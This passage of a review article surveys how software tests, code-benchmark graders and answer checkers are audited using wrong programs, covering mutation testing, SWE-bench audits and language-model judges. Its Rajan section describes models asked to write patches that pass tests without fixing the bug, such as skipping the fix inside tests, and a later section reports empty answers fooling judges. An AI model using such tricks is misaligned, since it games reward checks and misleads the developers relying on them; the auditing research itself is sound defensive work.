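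They also object to treating size as a confounder, a separate cause that creates a false link between mutation score and bug detection. Adding tests may catch more bugs because the new tests check more behaviour, which the mutation score measures. If so, holding size constant removes part of the real effect. Researchers cannot distinguish between these two explanations using a correlation alone.

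Their most technical objection concerns the correlation coefficient itself. Catching a bug is a yes-or-no outcome, and the correlation between such an outcome and a normally distributed score can't reach 1. If a share p of the suites catch the bug, the maximum is

r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The maximum is about 0.80 when half the suites catch the bug, and 0.58 when 90% do. In one case from the Java data, the pool had 6,068 tests, of which 23 exposed the bug. A random suite with a tenth of the pool misses all 23 with a probability of about 0.9²³, or 9%. So 91% of suites of that size catch the bug, and the correlation can't exceed 0.56 however informative the mutants are. At 11 of the 20 suite sizes that Papadakis and colleagues used, most bugs had a detection rate below 10% or above 90%.

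This cap accounts for some of the drop, but the amount varies by bug. At a detection rate of 90%, a correlation of 0.20 is only about a third of the maximum. At 99%, the formula gives a maximum of 0.27, so 0.20 would be a strong result.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Papadakis and colleagues ask whether the mutation score can identify the better of two suites with the same number of tests. A developer who keeps adding tests until they kill the mutants wants to know what the whole procedure achieves, including the effect of the extra tests, though those tests also take effort. Chen and colleagues built some suites to kill every killable mutant and others to reach full coverage. The mutant-killing suites caught more bugs but were also substantially larger, so that comparison alone can't show whether the mutants led to better tests or just more tests.

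Using surviving mutants as prompts for new tests is fairly well justified, because even the critics found that the highest-scoring suites caught more bugs than other suites of the same size. There is much less justification for ranking two similar suites by a difference of a few points in mutation score.

### Mutants in daily use at Google and Meta

Google shows surviving mutants to developers during code review. The system mutates only newly changed lines that the tests already execute. It plants one mutant per line and reports at most seven per file. Reviewers can ask for a test that kills a mutant, and developers can mark a mutant as not useful, which helps the system avoid similar ones.

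Petrović and colleagues analysed 14.7 million mutants that the system had generated since 2014, and used files from projects that measured only coverage as a comparison. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more test code they changed when they next edited it (a rank correlation of 0.9). In the comparison files, the correlation was slightly negative. New mutants also became less likely to survive as exposure grew (a correlation of −0.50), so the developers' tests were catching faults that the developers had not yet seen.

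Projects chose whether to join, so teams that already cared about testing may be over-represented. A lower survival rate is also evidence of better tests only if mutants resemble real bugs. To check whether they do, Petrović and colleagues took 1,502 high-priority bugs and planted mutants in the code before and after each fix. For 70% of the bugs, at least one mutant survived the tests before the fix but was caught once the developer added a test for the bug. That is close to the 73% in the Java study, although Petrović's programs came from a private company and included C++, Python and Go as well as Java.

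The researchers conclude that showing developers these mutants could have prevented the bugs, but they did not measure how many bugs the system prevented. A developer might have ignored the mutant, or written a test that detected the mutant but missed the bug. When the researchers inspected 50 of the bugs with no matching mutant, they found no suitable mutation operator for 23. They accept that mutants can help check whether a programmer implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether the programmer chose the right one.

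*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes software tests to catch planted faults. An engineer first describes in plain language a fault that would be serious, such as a leak of private data. A language model then plants a fault of that kind in existing code, creating a faulty version called a mutant. If the current tests miss the fault, the model writes a new test that passes on the original code and fails on the mutant. The researchers applied the system to 10,795 Android classes, where it produced 9,095 mutants and 571 new tests. Engineers who reviewed tests for Messenger and WhatsApp accepted 73% of them and judged 36% relevant to privacy.

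The system also uses a language model to filter out equivalent mutants. The filter's precision rose from 0.79 to 0.95, and its recall from 0.47 to 0.96, after simple preprocessing caught the easy cases.

Every accepted test catches at least one planted fault, since the system discards those that don't. Engineers found most of the tests worth keeping, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure how many real privacy faults the tests later caught. Because each test must pass on the current code, the method guards against future mistakes but can't expose an existing leak.

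### Graders and agents

Challen and Nordick apply mutation testing directly to graders. Their system, Questioner, marks students' Java and Kotlin programs by running them and a reference solution on the same random inputs. To decide how many inputs it needs, it makes mutants of the reference solution and adds inputs until it has rejected every mutant. For an exercise that asks whether three integers are in strictly increasing order, it generated nine mutants and needed 21 inputs to reject them all.

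If a mutant survives up to a set limit, Questioner shows it to the author. If the mutant is equivalent, the author suppresses it. Otherwise, the random inputs are too ordinary to expose it. In one exercise, a program must recognize 88 and 888 as secret numbers. Random integers will almost never include them, so the author has to add them by hand. The surviving mutants reveal this gap before any student submits a program.

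Between 2020 and 2024, one instructor used the system to write a bank of 771 questions, and the course never had to drop a quiz question because of an inaccurate grader. This record is better evidence about false negatives than false positives because, as Challen and Nordick observe, students complain loudly when a grader rejects a program they think is correct, but are quieter when it accepts a wrong one. They considered using real wrong submissions in place of mutants, but someone would first have had to identify them by hand. They have since collected millions of submissions, so they could compare the mutants with the mistakes students actually make, but they don't report doing so.

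Planted faults have proved harder to detect in AI agents, whose behaviour varies from run to run. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) planted seven defects in an airline customer-service agent, such as a deleted policy clause or a removed tool. Yadav then tested the agent on 50 hand-written tasks and on 90 scenarios that a language model generated from the agent's policy. A defect counted as detected if the pass rate fell by more than ten percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. The generated scenarios detected one of the seven defects, and the hand-written tasks detected none.

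Averaging was a large part of the problem. Twelve of the 90 generated scenarios involved the tool for cancelling reservations, and the intact agent passed eight of them, so removing the tool could lower the overall pass rate by at most nine points, which is below the threshold. On the hand-written tasks, the agent without the tool failed all three of the tasks that needed it and that the intact agent had passed. Yet total passes rose from 25 to 27, because random variation on other tasks outweighed the damage. When Yadav scored only the tasks that involved the tool, the loss was clear in both suites, though repeat runs showed that two of the three original passes on the hand-written tasks had been lucky.

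A developer who works from a failure list avoids this dilution by checking each failure separately. But one of Yadav's planted defects, the deletion of the clause on cancellations within 24 hours, improved the agent's results on the 13 hand-written tasks it affected, because the agent had been applying the clause too strictly. Despite the paper's title, Yadav planted all the defects, modelling them on known types of agent failure, and did not compare them with naturally occurring regressions.

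Kadir planted 1,440 faults in correct plugins across 30 specifications. Conventional tests, security scans and dependency checks missed most of them. Adding checks based on each plugin's specification raised the share detected by 74.7 percentage points, without rejecting any of 120 correct plugins. But the faults and the checks came from the same specifications, so a high detection rate was likely. Kadir also tried to move from planted faults to natural ones, with discouraging results.

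The 600 model-written plugins were meant as a more independent test, but none got far enough for the later checks to matter. All 112 plugins from the earlier batch that passed the first stage after repairs were faulty, and detection rose from 13% with the conventional checks to 100% with the full set. In a separate trial, a general-purpose security scanner found none of 16 publicly reported vulnerabilities in Moodle, an open-source learning platform. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the scanner was not the part of the system that had done well on planted faults. Kadir still warns against treating success on planted faults as evidence of success on real ones.

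### Faults chosen by rule, by concern or by frequency

The mutation operators in these studies produce faults by rule, and Meta's engineers choose faults by how much harm they would do. Neither method accounts for how often programmers make those mistakes. *The Care and Feeding of Wild-Caught Mutants* (Brown, Vaughn and colleagues, 2017) comes closer by deriving mutants from changes that programmers have made. Petrović and colleagues describe a similar system at Facebook, which learned its mutation operators from past changes that had introduced bugs. Its mutants survived existing tests more often than ordinary ones, but could be applied in fewer places in the code. Realism can also require many more mutants. For example, replacing each function call with every compatible alternative more than quadruples the number.

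These studies give good support to one part of failure-first design. Running a verifier on concrete wrong programs exposes gaps that running it on the reference solution can't, and people who see those gaps write tests that also catch other faults. The studies give much less evidence on whether a list of the most probable wrong answers works better than a list of mechanically generated ones. To find out, researchers could write two suites with the same number of tests, one to reject a model's frequent errors and the other to reject mutants, and compare them on fresh wrong programs from that model. Software engineers seldom had the data for this because a human programmer usually writes a given function once, but researchers can have a language model write it a hundred times and count the errors that recur.

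## Audits of code graders using wrong programs

Language models have written so many benchmark solutions that researchers can test graders on real model mistakes. Liu, Xia and colleagues introduced an early audit of this kind, EvalPlus, in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). They gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests, producing HumanEval+, which Iyengar later used to identify wrong programs. Measured pass rates fell because many programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones.

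EvalPlus generated its tests in bulk from the reference program. This is easy for a short function that takes a list of numbers, but much harder for a change to a large software project, where the input may be a database configuration or a folder of files. Most recent audits examine such changes, and many use SWE-bench.

A SWE-bench task consists of a problem reported on GitHub and the project's code from before the fix. The model writes a patch, which passes if it satisfies the tests that came with the developers' fix and breaks none of the older ones. The reference answer is the "gold patch" that the project's developers merged. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 after engineers screened 1,699. SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor with larger changes and several programming languages.

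### Two ways to strengthen SWE-bench

Developers write the tests in SWE-bench to confirm one particular fix, so the tests may accept wrong patches. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds tests in two stages, first from the reference patch and then from wrong patches.

In the first stage, a language model reads the issue, the gold patch and the existing tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any new tests that depend on incidental details of the gold patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, the system traces which lines of code affect the changed lines or depend on them, and the model writes tests for any of these lines that no test has executed.

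The second stage uses mutants to find errors on lines that the tests execute but don't check. The model writes up to two per task, and each must pass the original tests while behaving differently from the gold patch. Unlike mechanically generated mutants, these contain the kind of mistake a programmer might make after half understanding the problem. In one task, a file reader must recognise the missing-value marker "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. The mutant recognises "NO" and "no" but not "No", which the original tests don't include.

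Three language models vote on whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it is equivalent to the gold patch. On 100 mutants that the researchers also labelled by hand, the vote agreed with them 98 times. The system then looks for two kinds of mistake in the first-stage suite:

- A false positive is a non-equivalent mutant that passes. The model writes a new test that the mutant fails and the gold patch passes.
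- A false negative is an equivalent mutant that fails. The model loosens the test responsible.

Yu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task from Django, a web framework. The task is to change Django so that it passes a database password to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables must be strings, so the gold patch converts the password with `str()`. The original test uses only a string password, and 25 patches without the conversion pass it. All 25 fail a new test that uses an integer password.

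### What the new tests rejected

Yu and colleagues ran the strengthened suites on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from the 30 highest-ranked agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and the agent dropped to fifth place. In 251 of the 500 tasks, the new tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch. An earlier system, UTBoost, had rejected such patches in only ten tasks.

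Yu and colleagues call every rejected patch incorrect, which assumes that the new tests are right. When they inspected all 500 tasks by hand, they found 53, about one in ten, in which the tests enforced details of the gold patch, even though the automatic procedure included a step designed to prevent this. In a task from pytest, a testing tool, the new tests limited a piece of output to 42 characters because the gold patch happened to cut it off there. The researchers corrected the tests for all 53 tasks before calculating the results above. Leaving those tasks out instead reduced the number of rejected patches to 1,683, about 15% of the total.

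In the Django example, the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't strings. Readers may therefore disagree about whether the missing conversion is a bug that any careful programmer would avoid or a detail of the gold patch.

Yu and colleagues also measured how much each step contributed.

| Tests added to the original suite | Tasks where an accepted patch now fails | Average drop in score, in points |
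|---|---|---|
| Initial tests, from the issue and gold patch | 190 | 10.34 |
| Plus tests for lines not yet executed | 198 | 11.30 |
| Plus tests from mutants | 251 | 14.56 |

Tests derived from the reference account for more than three quarters of the total drop. The mutants added 3.26 points, more than three times as much as the step that covered unexecuted lines, and exposed a wrongly accepted patch in 53 more tasks.

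The comparison doesn't control for the number of tests. Yu and colleagues don't report how many each step added, so some of the gain from mutants may come from having more tests, which is the problem Papadakis and Chen disagreed about. They also always ran the mutant stage last, which put it at a disadvantage because the earlier steps had already caught the easy errors. But this order also means that nobody knows what a second round of ordinary tests would have caught in its place. The ablation is good evidence that mutants expose errors that a first pass from the reference misses, but it can't show which kind of test is more useful.

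### Imagined failures and observed failures

In SWE-ABS, a model reads the gold patch and then writes mutants with mistakes it has made up. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with programs that agents submitted. For each program that has passed a benchmark's tests, an auditing agent lists the requirements in the task description, looks for any the program may violate, and writes a test for each suspected violation. The reference solution must pass this test and the program must fail it. A second agent then reads the task description and decides whether it requires the behaviour being tested.

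Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 passing programs from five benchmarks and showed that 1,545 (34.4%) were wrong. This lowered the share of attempts counted as solved from 50.6% to 33.2%.

They also compared SWE-ABS with a scaled-down version of their own method on three of the benchmarks. The scaled-down version writes tests from the task description and reference, audits up to three programs per task, and runs every test on the task's other programs. SWE-ABS recovered 9.9% of the full audit's refutations. The tests the scaled-down version wrote before auditing any program recovered 13.4%, and adding the tests from its audits raised this to 72.4%.

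This is the most direct evidence so far that a list of observed failures is better than a list of imagined ones, but the measure favours TestJack. The full audit and the reduced version use the same model and procedure, so they are likely to find the same problems. The reduced version also gets credit for refuting the programs it has just examined.

That credit can explain only part of the result. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks written from scratch, three audits per task cover at most 339 of the 2,848 passing programs. The three-audit version still recovered about 900 of the full audit's 1,240 refutations, so several hundred programs must have failed a test written for another program's mistake. Agents repeat one another's errors often enough that a short list of observed failures catches many programs nobody has examined.

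However, the full audit had refuted only about half of the programs these tests rejected. SWE-ABS did no better on this measure. Yao and colleagues mainly blame task descriptions that imply a requirement without stating it. The full audit tends not to refute a program for lacking the implied behaviour, but a shared test rejects every program that lacks it. If the full audit judged those programs correctly, the shared tests rejected about as many correct programs as wrong ones.

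### Deliberate attacks on a grader

An auditor can also ask a model to write patches that pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan (2026) did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. The model saw the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, and proposed up to three patches that would cheat in this way. One such patch checked which functions were running and skipped the fix inside two of the tests. Another applied security settings only to the file names that appeared in the test.

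Some of the supposed exploits were correct fixes. Claude Sonnet 4 got patches through the tests on 14 tasks, but on three of these every passing patch was the gold patch or a trivial rewording of it. The first version of the study, from June 2026, counted all 14 and reported a rate of 28.6%. The November version excludes those three and reports 22.4%, or 11 tasks.

The mistake was far more common when the attacker couldn't see the gold patch. Of 91 passing patches that the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote under this condition, 28 matched the gold patch. The model called one of them a "minimal true fix". When a bug needs only a small change, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the right one, though the model may also have memorized the fix from its training data. Anyone who builds a failure list by asking a model for wrong answers should therefore check that the answers are wrong.

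Rajan first used a text comparison to remove passing patches that were copies of the gold patch. For each remaining patch, a language model wrote a script that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan compared the results with those of the gold patch. A patch can behave differently from the gold patch and still be a valid fix, so Rajan also gives a stricter count of tasks where the difference appeared on an input that the issue describes.

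| Attacker | Tasks that accept a patch unlike the gold patch | Same, on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the gold patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Every row used the same tests. A task counts as exposed if at least one wrong patch passes, so the rate rises with the attacker's skill, its knowledge of the gold patch and the number of attempts. The Sonnet 5.5 figures are averages over three runs. A single run with the gold patch exposed 28 or 29 tasks, while the three runs together exposed 35, or 71%. A test suite's attack rate therefore depends on the attack, just as a statistical test's power depends on the alternative. Rajan recommends naming the attacker and repeating the attack. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the rates may not hold for the other ten.

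#### Do exploitable tasks inflate scores?

If agents benefit from weak tests, they should pass exploitable tasks more often than other tasks. Rajan examined 134 submissions to SWE-bench and found that their pass rate was 28.6 points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit than on other tasks of the same rated difficulty.

Most of this gap arises because the attacker must get some patch through a task's tests to exploit it, which is easier on tasks that are easy to pass honestly. When Rajan instead selected every task the attacker had passed, whether with a right or wrong patch, the gap was almost as large, at 27.1 points. After pooling three attacks, Rajan found that agents still did better on exploitable tasks than on random sets of tasks that the attacker could pass (p = 0.014). But 35 of the 39 passable tasks were exploitable, leaving only four others for comparison.

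#### What agents submit

An attack on a test suite shows which wrong programs the suite accepts, but agents trying to solve the task may rarely write such programs. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on DeepSWE and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong, whereas Yao and colleagues had refuted 43.5% of passing programs on the same benchmark.

The two studies used different models and programs, but their rules for calling a program wrong probably explain more of the gap. In Rajan's sample, 542 patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two language models screened these patches, and both classified 47 as wrong. A stricter review by a model confirmed 12 of the 47, classified 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided. Rajan treats the final count as a lower bound. The two studies may have found similar numbers of deviations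 but used different standards for which ones mattered.

#### Looseness that attackers miss

Attackers can also overlook weak graders. Terminal-Bench-Science is a set of scientific computing tasks whose graders check outputs such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps. Rajan gave an agent up to an hour per task to find a way past each grader, and the agent failed on all 61 tasks it finished.

Rajan then took the reference outputs for 40 tasks and damaged them mechanically, for example by scaling values, adding noise, shuffling rows or cutting off the end. This produced 780 wrong outputs without using a language model. Five of the 40 graders accepted at least one wrong output. One grader checked only the number of rows in each table and the minimum value, so it gave full marks even when the locations of the optimum were missing. Another accepted a map in which every value was 34% too large.

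The attacking agent had finished four of these five tasks and scored nothing on them, and simpler attacks had missed all five. Multiplying the right answer by 1.34 doesn't give an attacker a shortcut to the reward, because the attacker would need the right answer first. But a program written in good faith could easily produce that map through a calibration error. Altered outputs are therefore useful to add to a failure list even when a determined attacker has found nothing, though they don't show how often a model would make each error.

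### Hard tasks can have weak tests

Yu and colleagues also applied their system to 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The best agent scored 45.89% on that benchmark and 78.80% on SWE-bench Verified, but the new tests lowered scores by similar amounts, an average of 16.46 points on SWE-bench Pro and 14.56 on Verified. Yu and colleagues conclude that difficulty and discriminating power are unrelated. Two benchmarks are too few to prove that, but enough to show that difficult tasks don't guarantee good tests.

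In the TestJack data, the share of passing programs that Yao and colleagues refuted rises steadily as the pass rate falls. This seems to suggest that harder benchmarks have weaker tests, but the last column of this table, calculated from their counts, points to a different explanation.

| Benchmark | Attempts that passed | Passing programs refuted | Wrong programs that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
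| SWE-bench Verified | 80.5% | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 64.7% | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 51.4% | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 45.7% | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 35.4% | 53.6% | 23% |

The last column is the false positive rate, assuming that every refuted program is wrong, every other passing program is right and every failing program is wrong. It hardly changes from one benchmark to the next. By this estimate, the tests for SWE-Marathon are no weaker than those for SWE-bench Verified. They are run on far more wrong programs, so by Bayes' rule wrong programs make up a larger share of those that pass. The estimate is rough, especially for SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, which had only 55 and 28 passing programs.

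In each of the 100 tasks in *LoLBench*, an agent must implement a written proposal for a large piece of software such as Python or Kubernetes. The best of 28 agents completed 14% of the tasks. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked the original test suites by altering one requirement at a time in the proposals and having a language model change the reference solution to match. The suites caught 61% of the 1,688 altered solutions.

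Peng and colleagues then added 622 tests aimed at the surviving mutants and 132 aimed at code that the original tests had not executed. The mutation score rose to 96%. They measured it on the same mutants that the new tests were written to reject, so it confirms that the tests work on their intended targets. It doesn't predict how many of an agent's mistakes the larger suite would catch. To estimate that, they would need mutants or agent-written programs that weren't used to write the tests.

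Tests that accept right programs don't necessarily reject wrong ones. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) asked coding agents to write complete test suites for 165 applications from a written specification. With the best model, 96.1% of the tests passed on the reference program, but the suites caught only 55.5% of the mutants. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 94.4% and 37.7%. Giving agents the reference program to run didn't help.

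These mutants are unusually hard to catch because each breaks a single requirement, and most fail exactly one test in the reference suite. The errors themselves are ordinary. For example, one application has to accept several file paths, and the mutant ignores all but the first. A suite that only supplies one path will miss the error. The agents understood the specifications well, since the programs they wrote from the same documents passed up to 93% of the reference tests. But their test suites were often too small and left out the combinations of inputs that would have exposed a fault.

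### Tests that reject correct work

The audits so far look for wrong programs among those that passed, so they can't find correct programs that failed. SWE-ABS loosens some over-strict tests, but only ones it added itself. It requires every mutant to pass the original tests, so it never examines a correct patch that those tests reject.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that started with 138 tasks its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that was not specified in the task description.

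One task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, is to improve its support for type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't name, so a working solution that uses another name fails. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

The 59.4% figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of all 500, but the real share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362. All 500 had passed the 2024 screening, in which three experts reviewed each task.

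Over-strict tests that require arbitrary details of the reference solution also favour models that remember it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included a reference to Django adding it in about version 4.1.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. After agents investigated them, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 broken. A separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. The maintainers have since released a repaired version.

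For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose tests that check too little as the main fault. The investigating agents' figure was 4.1%. Yu and colleagues had found a wrongly accepted patch in 97 of their 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, but the two studies looked for different things. OpenAI's filter drew on records of failed attempts, which tend to reveal tests that are too strict, and a task with several faults may count only under the most obvious one. Yu and colleagues examined only patches that had passed, and they counted a task if they rejected even one.

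An auditor who corrects for wrong programs that a grader accepts can easily assume that it rejects no correct ones. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had software maintainers review patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests, and assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that fails them. METR considered this assumption reasonable because of the 2024 screening, but OpenAI's findings cast doubt on it, at least for the harder tasks. The top agent's revised score of 62.20% in SWE-ABS likewise excludes patches that the new tests reject but includes no credit for correct patches that the original tests rejected.

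### Wrong programs in training data

Some of the programs that graders wrongly accept end up in training data. Rajan examined the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its developers had trained it on records of agents at work, keeping only those whose final patch passed the tests. Of 873 patches whose text differed from the correct fix, 19.4% also behaved differently from it on a case that the issue describes. A language model reviewed these and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. Most of the rest of these differed only in harmless ways, such as the order of results. The estimate of wrong patches is 6.4% if two reviewing models must agree and 10.5% if either one is enough.

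Rajan put the share of wrong fixes in two other public training sets at 5.4% and 2.3%. Two of the nine wrong fixes in the latter set came from tasks whose tests checked only unrelated changes the developers had made at the same time, so a patch that ignored the issue would still earn full reward.

These percentages are close to the false-positive mass (the share of rewarded outputs that are wrong) and much lower than the attack rates. A developer deciding how urgently to repair a grader should give them more weight than the attack rates, because they come from programs that earned a reward when no one had asked a model to cheat.

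Even so, an audit can't measure how much the wrong programs harmed the trained model. A patch that misses one case may still teach a model to navigate a large project, while a few patches that detect the tests may teach it to cheat. Errors that were rare during the audit can also become common during reinforcement learning. Rajan makes no claim about the effect on training. Researchers would have to measure that effect by training the same model twice, once with the flawed grader and once with a better one, and comparing the results on a test that neither grader influenced.

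## Audits of answer checkers and language-model judges

Many mathematics and science questions have one final answer, so a verifier only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. It can still reject right answers or accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that, on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Youden's index was therefore about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge. Developers still use judges because rule-based checkers work poorly outside mathematics. Huang and colleagues, for example, found that such checkers recognized only 35% to 58% of right answers to general science questions.

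### Rule-based checkers that reject right answers

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured wrong rejections without having anyone label answers. The method, a reverse form of mutation testing, rewrites a reference answer in a way that can't change its meaning, such as adding a full stop or leaving a fraction unreduced. The rewritten answer must be right, so a checker that rejects it has provably made an error.

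Xin tested four checkers on rewrites of 4,990 reference answers. Two were modes of math-verify, a widely used open-source library, one for answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and one for plain expressions. The third checker cleans up both answers and compares them as strings. The fourth, a "cascade", compares strings, then numbers within a tolerance, then algebraic forms.

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Without synthetic reference answers |
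|---|---|---|
| String comparison | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| math-verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| math-verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 57.5% |

The audit scored each checker only on the forms of answer it is said to handle, so the four sets of rewrites overlap but are not identical. Xin nevertheless describes the 41-point gap as a difference on identical inputs. Xin also created 2,000 synthetic reference answers, because sets and intervals are rare in existing data. Without those, the gap shrinks to 31 points and the top two checkers change places. More telling, the two modes of math-verify disagreed on 49.9% of pairs, so two laboratories could both report using math-verify and get very different scores from the same outputs.

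Most of the wrong rejections had trivial causes, and whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures in LaTeX mode. That figure partly reflects Xin's choice of rewrites, because half of them changed only whitespace or punctuation, and real outputs won't contain them in the same proportions. Still, LaTeX mode rejected 37% of those rewrites and none of the 2,062 that left a fraction unreduced. Its weak point was text cleanup, which is much easier to fix than algebra. The cascade never called an equivalent answer wrong, but it crashed or returned no verdict on 12.7% of them.

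In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled four responses from a model to each of about 250,000 mathematics problems and ran them through Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker common in training software. Two language models then re-examined the 226,000 responses that the checker had rejected despite correct formatting. Both models judged 87,000 of these (38.5%) to be correct, and the researchers agreed with all but one of the 200 they inspected by hand. The most common causes of the wrong rejections were ordinary words in one of the two answers being compared, differences in formatting, and differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

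The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken. The false negative rate, which is the share of right answers that the checker rejected, must be much lower, because the checker rejected fewer than a quarter of roughly a million responses. If most of the responses it accepted were right, the false negative rate was a little over 10%, close to the figure for MATH-500.

An error of this size can still waste a lot of training. Xu and colleagues trained two models with GRPO on 5,000 hard problems and found that the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of outputs. Early in training, the checker found no right answer among the eight outputs for half of the prompts, while the language-model judges found none for 35%. In GRPO, every advantage is zero when all eight outputs get zero reward, so the policy learned nothing from some problems it had solved in at least one output.

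Their remedy, TinyV, is a small language model that rechecks every answer the rule-based checker rejects. It adds about 6% to the computation needed for training. With TinyV, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all of that gain came from a benchmark of hard-to-verify answers that the researchers had assembled themselves, where accuracy rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. On the other three, accuracy changed by about a point in either direction. These results may understate the benefit, because the researchers scored those three with Prime Verifier, which could have rejected some of the newly learned right answers. But they had also trained on problems where the checker was known to err, which favours TinyV. Because TinyV rechecks only rejected answers, it can't reduce false positives and may increase them. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's false positive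 rate is unreported.

### What a list of wrong answers misses

A developer who tested these checkers only on wrong answers would miss the correct answers they reject. The plain-expression mode of math-verify could reject every item on a failure list while also rejecting almost half of the equivalent rewrites. In failure-first design, the developer therefore also runs the verifier on correct answers that look different from the reference. Rewrites like Xin's can easily supply thousands of them.

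Xin also tested changes that make an answer wrong. One checker, the cascade, rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more. This is because the cascade allows a relative error of 0.01%, which is exactly the difference between 10,000 and 10,001. It accepted 16% of the off-by-one answers overall, but that figure depends only on how many references in the sample were at least 10,000.

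A failure list could easily miss this fault too. Suppose a tester includes "off by one" and tries it on a question whose answer is 12. The cascade rejects 13, so the tester crosses the error off the list. To catch the fault, the tester has to try the same mistake on answers of different sizes.

### Judges on ordinary and disputed answers

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests verifiers that are given a reference answer. It pairs each of 1,000 questions with one right and one wrong response, taken from the outputs of 22 models and labelled by at least two people. The best judge classified 95.9% of the responses correctly. The rule-based math-verify classified 67.0% correctly overall, but only 51.6% when the answer was a string of text, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

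A harder version contains 1,000 responses on which five strong judges had split three to two. Of these, 709 were wrong, which Yan and colleagues attribute to the tendency of larger models to accept wrong answers. On this set, math-verify scored 76.0% and GPT-4o scored 72.6%. A checker that rejected everything would score 70.9%, so the set favours strict checkers, much as a failure list does. It is also a poor measure of the five judges used to select it. At most three of them can be right about any response, so their average accuracy would be at most about 60% if they repeated their verdicts, and it was 61%. The best of the other judges reached 87.9%.

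A second benchmark, also named *VerifyBench* (2025), by Li and colleagues, covers mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, with about 1,000 questions in each. It includes right answers in varied forms and answers with subtle mistakes, so it tests both whether a verifier rejects right answers and whether it accepts wrong ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, models trained specially as verifiers did better on it than general models but missed some valid variants.

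Newer judges show the same gap between ordinary and disputed answers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), recent models including GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were about 96% accurate overall but only 60% to 70% accurate on ambiguous cases. With the basic prompt, 359 of the 406 errors were on those cases. A longer prompt with examples raised accuracy on them from 62% to 66% but slightly lowered overall accuracy.

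### Answers with no content

A judge can do well on such benchmarks and still accept an answer with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested judges on ten such answers. Some were blank or a single punctuation mark, and others were stock phrases that introduce a solution. Each judge received the question and the reference answer and had to decide whether the response matched. The researchers used five sets of questions and also ran the judges on the first VerifyBench.

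| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Empty answers accepted, average | Empty answers accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on graded answers | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
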